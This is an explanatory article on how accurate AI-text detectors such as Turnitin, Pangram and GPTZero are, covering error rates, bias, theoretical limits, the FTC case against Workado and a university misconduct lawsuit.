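Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 tools, including Turnitin, for *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023). None reached 80% accuracy, and most of their errors were passing AI text as human. GPTZero also erred mostly in that direction in the tests for *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), where it correctly passed 98% of human research abstracts but caught only 24% of ChatGPT's. In 2023, an honest student's risk of being falsely flagged depended heavily on which tool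 the teacher used.

Detector makers were claiming accuracy of 99% or more, usually without a shared test. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built one from more than six million AI texts by 11 models in 8 genres. They ran 12 detectors on it, and many did badly on text from unfamiliar models or generation settings. Altered text was also harder to detect.

### Commercial detectors now

The best commercial tools now make far fewer false positives on ordinary English prose than the seven that Liang tested. Several teams have measured this. For example, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compares detectors with human readers. The last column of the table gives the highest false positive rate for Pangram consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

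| Test | Human texts | Pangram's wrong flags | GPTZero's wrong flags | Upper limit for Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 150 | 3 | 1 | about 5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 | 14 | 0.15% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | not tested | 0.1% |

These tests used several versions of each product, and many of the texts were published prose, which may differ from coursework. The strictest labels also did well on the admissions essays, which are closer to student writing.

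Detectors with low false positive rates still caught most AI text. Jabarian and Imas found that, at a threshold of 0.5, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%, and Originality.ai missed 2.7% to 37%.

Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages in the same test. A year earlier, its competitor Pangram had reported a rate of 9.24% for it in the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). Originality.ai may have improved since then, and the two tests used different texts, but a competitor's benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a tool.

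None of the tests in the table included Turnitin, so a university that uses it cannot rely on their results.

Good detectors can disagree about the same article. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, of which Pangram had labeled 500 AI and 500 human. GPTZero classified 108 of the "AI" articles as human and 10 of the "human" articles as AI or mixed. Nobody knew whether people or AI had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

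General-purpose chatbots have also become capable detectors, which they were not when the Texas instructor consulted ChatGPT in 2023. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had written the prose of 860 documents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 55% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The best models now match trained detectors overall. But 94% accuracy does not show how many of the errors were human writing flagged as AI and how many were AI text that the model missed, and a teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot has not set a false positive rate.

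### Why a test expires

Detection rates can fall suddenly when a new AI model appears. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a general science journal. They then trained detectors on text from some versions and tested them on text from others, keeping the false positive rate at about 1%.

Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of rewrites by its next model, but they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. Retraining only on new models does not solve the problem, because detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4.

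A lower detection rate matters to honest writers even if the false positive rate stays the same, because a larger share of the flags will be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 1,500 of them AI-written, 94% of the flags were right. If students switched to a model whose essays the detector catches only 3.8% of the time, it would correctly flag 57 essays and wrongly flag 85, so only 40% of the flags would be right.

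An institution could run a separate detector for each AI model and flag a text if any of the detectors flags it. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. Together they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. Trying an essay in one free detector after another until one flags it is the same mistake. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

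Pangram, which the AI conference NeurIPS used to screen submissions in 2026, behaved like the single detector, missing 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only when Pangram labeled the text fully human. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version they had tested, so its successor needs a new test.

Testers also need to know when to retest a detector on a new AI model. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing the new model's vocabulary with that of earlier models, which requires only a sample of its writing. The more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model's text was at detecting the other's, with a rank correlation of −0.85. This pattern comes from one kind of text, so the comparison can help testers decide when to retest but can't replace the retest.

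### Writers and texts that draw more false flags

The 61% figure for non-native writers remains in circulation. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites it in an article urging British universities to be cautious, and argues that false positive rates are worst for students who learned English later. Do, who runs an education technology company, also acknowledges a study in which a detector passed all 160 genuine student assignments. (By the rule of three, that result allows a rate of up to 1.9%.)

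Some detectors may no longer wrongly flag non-native English writers more often than others. A study of essays by applicants to a competitive American master's program found no evidence that GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken English tests, more often than others. However, these applicants probably write better English than many students who are still learning it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* reports that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

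*Style as a Confound*, by Park, Jeong and Kim, tested detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native researchers. The four older detectors, which rely on word predictability, each wrongly flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a more elaborate calculation, flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none.

The study tested each manuscript before and after a native-speaking editor polished it, but it included no native writers for comparison. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%, so an honest author cannot count on better English to prevent a wrong flag. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers.

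The evidence on how Turnitin's detector treats non-native writers comes mainly from the company. In 2023 its chief product officer told The Markup that the detector's training data included multilingual students' writing and that early results showed no bias. Liang was skeptical and wanted to see outside evaluations. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

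Chambers and Kelley tested the complaint that detectors flag autistic writers more often. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, so they repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums after the researchers allowed for other features of the text. They could not confirm who was autistic, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release. They also tested only one old detector, so the result may not apply to current commercial tools.

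Even for that one detector, published rates vary widely. Park and colleagues reported that it flagged 93% of manuscripts, and a similar open detector flagged 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages. Genre alone seems unlikely to explain a range from 2% to 95%. The teams may have set up the tool or read its output differently, so anyone comparing published rates needs to know the exact version and settings.

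Text length affects better tools too. Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero on restaurant reviews of under 50 words. Error rates also vary by language. Originality.ai had a false positive rate of 8% in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), compared with 0.1% in English. Visokay and colleagues did not use Binoculars on non-English web pages because it had caught only 15% of the AI texts in their multilingual test.

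Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. Theologians may have used AI more, or their prose may look more like AI output. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, which supports the second explanation, but that analysis mixed original and AI-rewritten abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the older abstracts in any subject.

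### Human readers

A person who suspects AI use can be a worse judge than a detector. Russell and colleagues hired nine native English speakers to read articles from American publications alongside AI-written articles with the same titles. The four readers who did not use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4 out of 5. They tended to treat unusual words or a neutral tone as signs of AI.

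Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Over five rounds covering 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once, when it missed an AI article. It wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but by the rule of three its true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round, and another caught only 17% of the AI articles when a newer model wrote them. The researchers also recruited four of the experts because their backgrounds resembled that of the first high scorer. Results from five people chosen this way cannot show how well frequent ChatGPT users in general would do.

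The admissions officers in the essay study were less accurate, despite their professional experience with student writing. Five of them rated essays on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given a random human essay and a random AI essay, they had a 70% chance of rating the AI essay as more AI-like, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The researchers used GPTZero's verdicts as the correct answers, so some of the officers' apparent mistakes may have been GPTZero's.

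People also struggle to recognize AI text in live conversation. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute chat.

### A theoretical limit and a reply

Schnell's formula for the lowest possible error depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues had earlier proved a related limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), using AUROC. This is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

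The limit depends on TV, the same total variation distance between human and AI writing that Schnell's formula uses. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875.

The proof rests on another property of TV. It is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so at every threshold

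detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

A detector's detection rate cannot exceed 1, or its false positive rate plus TV, the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, this limit starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. The area below it is the highest possible AUROC. The limit is more useful than the AUROC for setting a policy because it gives the highest possible detection rate at a chosen false positive rate. If TV is 0.5 and a school tolerates a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector catches 51% of AI text.

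Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models became better at imitating people. Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that this was too pessimistic, because a detector may have more than one sample to judge. As the number of samples grows, the total variation distance between the human and machine collections, a measure of how well they can be told apart, approaches its maximum of 1 exponentially fast. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), notes that longer texts also help.

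Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. With a single sentence, the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text on this feature is 0.2, and a detector that uses only this feature cannot have an AUROC above 0.68. With 25 independent sentences, TV is about 0.69 and the limit rises to 0.95. With 100, the limit is above 0.99.

Evidence accumulates more slowly in practice, because sentences in the same essay are not independent, and a teacher may have only one short answer to examine. Collecting more of a student's work may not solve the problem. The calculation treats each sample as an independent draw from human writing in general, but one student's essays share that student's habits. If the student's natural style resembles AI prose, more essays could raise the detector's confidence without correcting its error.

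For now, complete passages by AI models are easy to tell from human ones. In Jabarian and Imas's main test, Pangram's lowest AUROC for any genre and model was 0.998. By Sadasivan's formula, that requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.93 between AI and human text, where 1 would mean no overlap. The overlap is probably larger when AI imitates a particular author, since the detectors that Epoch AI tested caught fewer of those passages.

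## Stating accuracy to buyers and users

A company that has measured its detector's errors still has to explain them to buyers, and many companies boil them down to one accuracy percentage. Accuracy is the share of all test items, human and AI, that the detector classifies correctly. With b, d and f as in the precision formula,

accuracy = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

Two detectors can have the same accuracy but wrongly flag very different numbers of human texts. Suppose AI wrote half the texts in a test. A detector that catches 95% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the human texts is 97% accurate, and so is one that catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%. Among 900 essays written by students without AI, the first would wrongly flag 9 and the second 45.

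An accuracy figure depends just as much on the mix of texts tested. In a white paper on its detector, Turnitin (2024) rejects accuracy as a measure because it is "too easily manipulated". If people wrote 99 of 100 test texts and AI wrote the other, a program that labels every text human is 99% accurate but misses the AI text.

Buyers also misstate the figures they receive. In April 2023 the University of Southern California (2023) told its staff that, according to Turnitin, the new detector was at best 97% accurate and had a false positive rate of at least 1%. That May, THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of less than 1%.

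### The Workado case

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, of advertising an accuracy figure that it could not support. Workado offered a detector that highlighted sentences likely to be AI-written. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado promised on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

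Workado's underlying model was a free one that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado ran no tests of its own and took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text.

The students had also published results for non-academic text, which was closer to what Workado's marketing customers submitted. On a mix of such texts by humans and AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI texts. The complaint gives no false positive rate, although it mentions the harm to a student wrongly accused of cheating. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Workado presented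 wrong flags as a strength in one ad, which claimed the tool was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

The FTC's April 2025 press release and later summaries gave the model's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose text as 53%, but the complaint gives that number as a detection rate. The complaint also calls the tool barely better than a coin toss. A coin would also flag half of the human texts, so the comparison makes the model look worse than it was.

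The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025, which the commissioners approved 3–0, forbids Workado to make any claim about how well a detector works unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must keep that evidence, along with any test results or complaints that contradict the claim, email its subscribers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports. The order covers text and image detectors and runs for at least 20 years. It imposes no fine and lets Workado keep selling its detector. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

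Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked the FTC to require independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to state on its website how effective its tools are. The FTC declined both requests, saying the existing terms were adequate. Yet the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one clause still refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence".

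The order does not directly help the people whose writing the detector judged. Only subscribers receive the notice, and it does not suggest that they reconsider old results. In it, Workado says it hopes they will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

The order does not bind other sellers, but the law against deceptive advertising still applies to them. According to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about training and testing.

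### Turnitin's document rate

Turnitin has published far more about its errors than Workado did, but its figures need careful reading. Its model scores a window of a few hundred words from 0 to 1, then moves forward one sentence and scores the next window. Each sentence's score is a weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it. The detector labels a sentence as AI if its score passes a threshold, and the report gives the percentage of sentences with that label. A reported 60% therefore means that the detector labeled 60% of the sentences as AI, not that there is a 60% chance the student cheated.

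In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many Pangram users make the same mistake. They read the percentage as the tool's confidence, which Pangram reports separately.

In the November 2026 version of its FAQ, Turnitin promises a false positive rate under 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing". Turnitin means that it counts a human-written document as a false positive only when the detector scores it at 20% or more, so an honest essay that scores 15% does not count as an error. The wording makes no sense if read literally, because a human-written document contains no AI writing.

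Turnitin says that before every update it checks its false positive rate on more than 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. According to the 2024 white paper, AIW-2, the model introduced in December 2023, flagged 0.51% of 719,877 papers from before 2019, or about 3,700. The first model flagged 0.70%. With this many papers, the margin of error is only about 0.02 percentage points.

A bigger uncertainty is whether those papers resemble the ones teachers check now. On a separate set of about 9,000 human-written essays, AIW-2 flagged 0.87% of those by native English speakers and 0.86% of those by learners. The similar rates support Turnitin's claim that the model treats the two groups alike, but both are about 1.7 times the headline figure. Turnitin also adjusts its models in response to results on the 700,000 papers, so that test is not fully independent.

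### Two different sentence rates

Turnitin has published two figures that it calls the sentence-level false positive rate. In 2023 its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, gave a figure of around 4% in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*. The white paper's figure is 0.33%.

The second figure is a false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of sentences in human-written papers that the detector labels AI. Chechitelli explained her figure as the chance that a highlighted sentence is human-written, which depends on the share of all sentences that AI wrote. At the white paper's sentence rates of 95% detection and 0.33% false positives, about 3% of highlighted sentences would be human-written if AI had written 10% of all sentences, and nearly 15% if AI had written 2%.

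The ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* also repeats Turnitin's 4% figure as a false positive rate, which could mislead readers into thinking that Turnitin highlights one in 25 of an honest student's sentences.

Chechitelli added that 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences are right next to actual AI writing. A student who used AI for one paragraph may therefore have their own neighboring sentences highlighted too, which could matter in a dispute over how much help the student had. Turnitin's October 2026 update to its English model was meant to improve accuracy at these transitions between human and AI writing.

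### The asterisk and the text Turnitin misses

Turnitin found more false positives among documents in which it detected less than 20% AI writing. At first it marked those scores with an asterisk. Since July 2024 it has shown only the asterisk and highlighted no text, so teachers can see that the detector found something but have no percentage to cite against the student.

The company lets some AI text go undetected so that it makes fewer wrong flags. According to the FAQ, a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. AIW-2 caught 91% of a test set of AI and mixed documents, but 78% of AI documents reworded by a paraphrasing tool. It caught 99% of texts from Meta's Llama-2 and 77% of those from GPT-4, so a single detection rate would have depended on which AI models the testers chose.

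The percentage can be too high or too low. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin. The results suggested that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use. The FAQ explains some of the overstatement. In documents of only a few hundred words, the prediction is mostly "all or nothing", so the detector can label a mixed text entirely AI.

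### What changed from 2023 to 2026

Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes, and its other product pages record frequent changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Launch, with no way for institutions to hide the AI indicator |
| May 2023 | New logic for the first and last sentences of a document, which drew more wrong flags |
| December 2023 | AIW-2 replaces the first model and detects more paraphrased AI text |
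| July 2024 | Numbers disappear for scores of 1% to 19%, and a second highlight color marks AI-paraphrased text |
| August 2025 | Detection of text from "bypassers", tools that reword AI text to avoid detection |
| August 2026 | The second highlight color disappears |
| October 2026 | New English model architecture, and separate models for Turkish, German and Dutch |

Administrators can now switch the indicator off. Turnitin runs detectors for seven languages, including earlier models for Spanish, Japanese and Arabic, and an error rate for English is weak evidence of how accurate the other six are.

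For nine days, a bug introduced in Turnitin's December 2023 release let its detector score documents shorter than the 300-word minimum. Turnitin acknowledged that those scores were probably less accurate.

Turnitin does not rescore old reports after an update. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might receive different scores. A teacher comparing the scores could mistake a change in the detector for a change in the student's behavior.

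The same problem affects Turnitin's own statistics. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* reports that 14.8% of English submissions scored 80% or more between October 2025 and February 2026, against 3.3% in mid-2023. Students may well have used more AI, but the later figure comes from a newer model that catches more of it.

### The risk over a whole degree

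A student's risk of a wrong flag builds up over a degree. If each piece of work has the same chance f of a wrong flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in n pieces is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A calculation attributed to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, applies Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to a four-year degree. It estimates that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of work, based on more than 30 courses with about five assessments each and many problems per assessment. If instructors ran every piece through the detector, 5% to 10% of students would be wrongly flagged at least once.

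The table gives the results for that rate, Pangram's claimed rate of 1 in 25,000 on academic essays, and the 0.51% in Turnitin's white paper.

| Pieces checked | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 150 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 99% |

The number of pieces is the weakest part of the original estimate because it counts separate problems, many of which would have short answers. Turnitin does not process English texts under 300 words, and Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* advises against checking single-sentence responses, mathematics and formulaic text. The row for 150 pieces (30 courses with five assessments each) is a more realistic upper range for essay-length work. A university that ignored Pangram's advice and checked every short answer would probably get a higher error rate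 than 1 in 10,000.

The assumption that every student runs the same risk of a wrong flag is also doubtful. Suppose 10,000 students each submit 500 pieces to a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000. The detector will produce about 500 wrong flags. If every student runs the same risk, about 490 students receive at least one. If the detector instead errs only on the work of 100 students, and wrongly flags 1% of it, about 99 students receive all 500 flags, roughly five each. At the same overall error rate, unequal risk always lowers the number of students affected, but those students look like repeat offenders, and each new flag seems to confirm the last.

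The original calculation also describes the affected students as "falsely accused", although not every wrong flag leads to an accusation.

Readers also misread the false positive rate. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint, who runs a romance book community, took a rate of 1 in 10,000 to be the chance that a flagged text is human-written. At that rate, if AI had written 2% of the texts and the detector caught 85% of those, about 1 flag in 175 would be wrong. That would still be an excellent result.

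### Who ran the test

Pangram contrasts its rate of 1 in 25,000 with Turnitin's 1 in 200. But each company measured its own product on its own collection of essays, and Pangram says running the same thorough benchmark on competitors would cost too much. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, advises skepticism about company-reported rates in real-world use, and notes that four Pangram employees co-wrote a University of Maryland preprint that relied on Pangram's detector.

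Vendors can also cite outside results that no longer apply. Turnitin's white paper cites three independent comparisons in which its detector produced no false positives, but those studies tested the first model, which AIW-2 had already replaced.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Turnitin warns that its score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". It gave the same warning in its launch FAQ (Turnitin, 2023), where it also told institutions they could not switch the indicator off.

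There is a good case for leaving the decision to the school, because Turnitin doesn't know the student or whether the course allowed AI. Some institutions take the warning seriously. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites it as one reason why a score cannot support punishment under Canada's balance-of-probabilities standard.

But the warning's phrase "sole basis" does not explain how much weight a score deserves alongside other evidence, or why other evidence is needed. On the white paper's figures, AIW-2 was about 180 times as likely to flag an AI or mixed document as a human one (91.2% divided by 0.51%). If AI had contributed to 15% of papers, about 97% of flags would be right, and a teacher who worked this out might reasonably wonder why further evidence was necessary. One reason is that the rates are averages, and a particular student's prose may be far more prone to wrong flags. Another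 is that a correct flag still doesn't establish that the student broke a rule.

Students cannot see Turnitin's AI report unless an instructor downloads it and shares it with them, so an accused student may never learn that the company warns against relying on the score alone.

A vendor can do more by changing the product than by warning users. Turnitin made one misuse harder when it stopped displaying scores under 20%. Its purple highlights had marked text as both AI-generated and AI-paraphrased, which a teacher could read as a sign that the student had tried to hide something. Because of that risk, Turnitin tuned the feature in 2024 to limit false paraphrasing labels, but it still mislabeled 2.9% of plain AI sentences. In August 2026 Turnitin removed the color, partly to "reduce the risk of unwarranted academic misconduct reviews".

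These changes suggest that a maker owes more than a warning. When a company sells a detector to schools for academic integrity, disciplinary use is the most predictable misuse. A disclaimer can be enough for unusual uses that the company never imagined, but for this one the company also owes clear error rates and a product that does not invite the mistake. Workado's advertising instead warned customers that AI-detected writing could affect how professors grade essays, which gave people a reason to fear the results of a detector the company had never tested.

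### A model disclosure

A better disclosure could borrow from model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. It could also include the information that the FTC requires Workado to keep on record: the test data and their sources, the proportion of human and AI items, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, the reasons why the data suit the expected use, and confusion matrices, which are tables that count right and wrong verdicts for each kind of text.

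The table applies those ideas to Turnitin's English detector.

| A buyer should learn | What Turnitin has published |
|---|---|
| Version and date of the tested model | Detailed rates for AIW-2, from 2024. The architecture changed in October 2026 |
| What counts as a flag | A score of 20% or more. The sentence threshold is not public |
| False positive rate and number of texts | Under 1% on more than 700,000 papers. For AIW-2, 0.51% |
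| Detection rate for each AI model | 77% to 99% for three older models. The FAQ names newer ones without rates |
| Results for different writers | 0.86% for learners of English and 0.87% for native speakers, for AIW-2 |
| Shortest reliable text | 300 words of prose |
| Effect of permitted editing | Grammar checkers did not trigger a flag "in most cases" |
| Separation of tuning and test data | A held-out set for detection, but tuning in response to the false positive test |
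| Who ran the test | Turnitin |
| Uses to avoid | Treating the score as the sole basis for action |

Vendors could help people who will never read a white paper by stating precision at several base rates, such as 2% and 15%, and one person's risk of a false flag over 40 essays. They should also define "flag" in the same terms that the interface uses. Epoch AI, for example, counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss on AI text and would have counted it as an error on human text. A vendor could improve both of its published rates by counting "Mixed" as a flag on AI text but not on human text.

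Vendors have reasons to withhold some of this information. Turnitin refuses to name the paraphrasing and bypassing tools it can detect because the list would help students evade the system. That is reasonable, and the same argument applies to the sentence threshold. It is weaker for detection rates by AI model. Students could use those rates to choose the model that the detector misses most, but Turnitin published them itself in 2024, and researchers also publish them. The argument hardly applies to false positive rates, because knowing that a detector wrongly flags 0.9% of learners' essays does not help anyone disguise an AI essay.

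Frequent updates are a more practical obstacle, since a full report on each version would cost money and soon be out of date. But Turnitin already reruns its false positive test before each release, so it could include the result, date and number of papers in the release notes at little extra cost. Its February 2026 notes mention only a "low false positive rate".

Turnitin also cautions that it may not be able to explain an individual prediction feature by feature, because the model learned many patterns that work together. A student therefore can't expect to learn why a particular sentence was highlighted. The company can still report how often it wrongly highlights sentences in essays of the same length and kind, which is the figure an accused student would need.

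## Using a detector's flag in a school or university

Turnitin's warning leaves the decision to the school, so the outcome for a flagged student depends on the school's inquiry. Schools have made mistakes at every step, from choosing to run a detector to deciding the final appeal. In England and Wales, students can take an unfair outcome to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct puts the burden of proof on the university.

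### Whether to run a detector

Teachers have good reason to want help identifying AI-written work. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of the Australian assignments it processed between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI, and that 10% were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures come from Turnitin's own detector, but false positives could explain little of the 10% unless they are many times more common than the company says. If AI wrote 10% of essays, and a detector caught 85% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones, about 90% of its flags would be correct.

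Honest students also lose out when classmates earn grades with undisclosed AI work. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to be sure a person has used AI. He added that doing nothing would be very counterproductive if students concluded they could get away with it.

Detectors may deter some cheating, though the evidence is thin. The share of submissions with very high Turnitin scores rose after 2023 while universities were using the detector, but it might have risen more without it.

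Teachers without a detector still suspect students, and their suspicions can be less accurate than a detector's. In Russell and colleagues' study, readers who did not use AI for writing wrongly flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI-generated. At Texas A&M–Commerce in 2023, an instructor relied on ChatGPT's answers about who had written the essays instead of using a detector.

Some schools check only the essays that a teacher already suspects. This exposes fewer honest students to a wrong flag. It also raises the base rate (the share of checked essays written with AI) if the teacher's suspicions are reasonably accurate. If they are close to guesswork, the base rate hardly changes and the teacher's prejudices determine whose work is checked.

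Pasting an essay into an outside tool also raises a privacy concern, because it sends a student's work to another company. Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled for using AI in an exam, complained about this to a state tribunal. The judge dismissed the complaint in *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025), noting that Yang had cited no law against using AI software to investigate cheating and that the answers in the exhibits did not identify their writer. The privacy question could be harder if an essay had the student's name on it.

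### After a flag: Newby v. Adelphi University

*AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, by the law firm Steptoe, advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. At Adelphi, a private university on Long Island, New York, a professor gave a zero before any such conversation.

Orion Newby, who is autistic, submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam on 7 November 2024, during his first semester. A tutor from Bridges, Adelphi's support program for students with autism and similar conditions, had helped him with it. His professor, who knew he was in the program, gave the essay a zero on 17 November and met with him three days later.

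Newby and the professor disagree about what Newby said at that meeting. The professor reported that Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative AI features. Newby says he told the professor that his help with grammar came from a tutor, not from Grammarly.

The professor reported Newby to Adelphi's academic integrity officer the same day. He cited a Turnitin score of 100% and wrote that the essay "does not carry the voice that I associate with Orion". *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* (2026) notes that the report gave no details of how Turnitin had reached the score. Newby objected in writing at once. His parents had run the essay through two AI detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

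On 3 December the officer told Newby that the professor had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be blocked from registering for classes. The professor, apparently surprised, emailed Newby the next day. He had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but its system seemed to treat a student as "responsible unless you contest the claim again". He suggested that Newby send a short reply repeating that AI had not written the essay.

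Newby appealed on 5 December, saying he had been given neither an impartial hearing nor an adviser. The same officer refused the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient. The penalty was only a workshop, but a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion, so the family sued in July 2025.

Justice Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby on 28 January 2026. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) called Adelphi's finding and its rejection of the appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", because the professor's email had undermined the charge. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser that its student code promises, failed to consider the two other detectors, and let one officer decide both the case and the appeal. Marber ordered Adelphi to expunge the record and cancel the sanction, but did not order the tuition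 refund Newby had requested.

Marber did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether Newby had used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstates the ruling by reporting that the court found he had not. Some reports also mistakenly call the ruling federal, which GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) corrects. Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging an institution's decisions. The state's "Supreme Court" is a trial court, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision, and no news outlet appears to have reported an appeal. Newby's mother said the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

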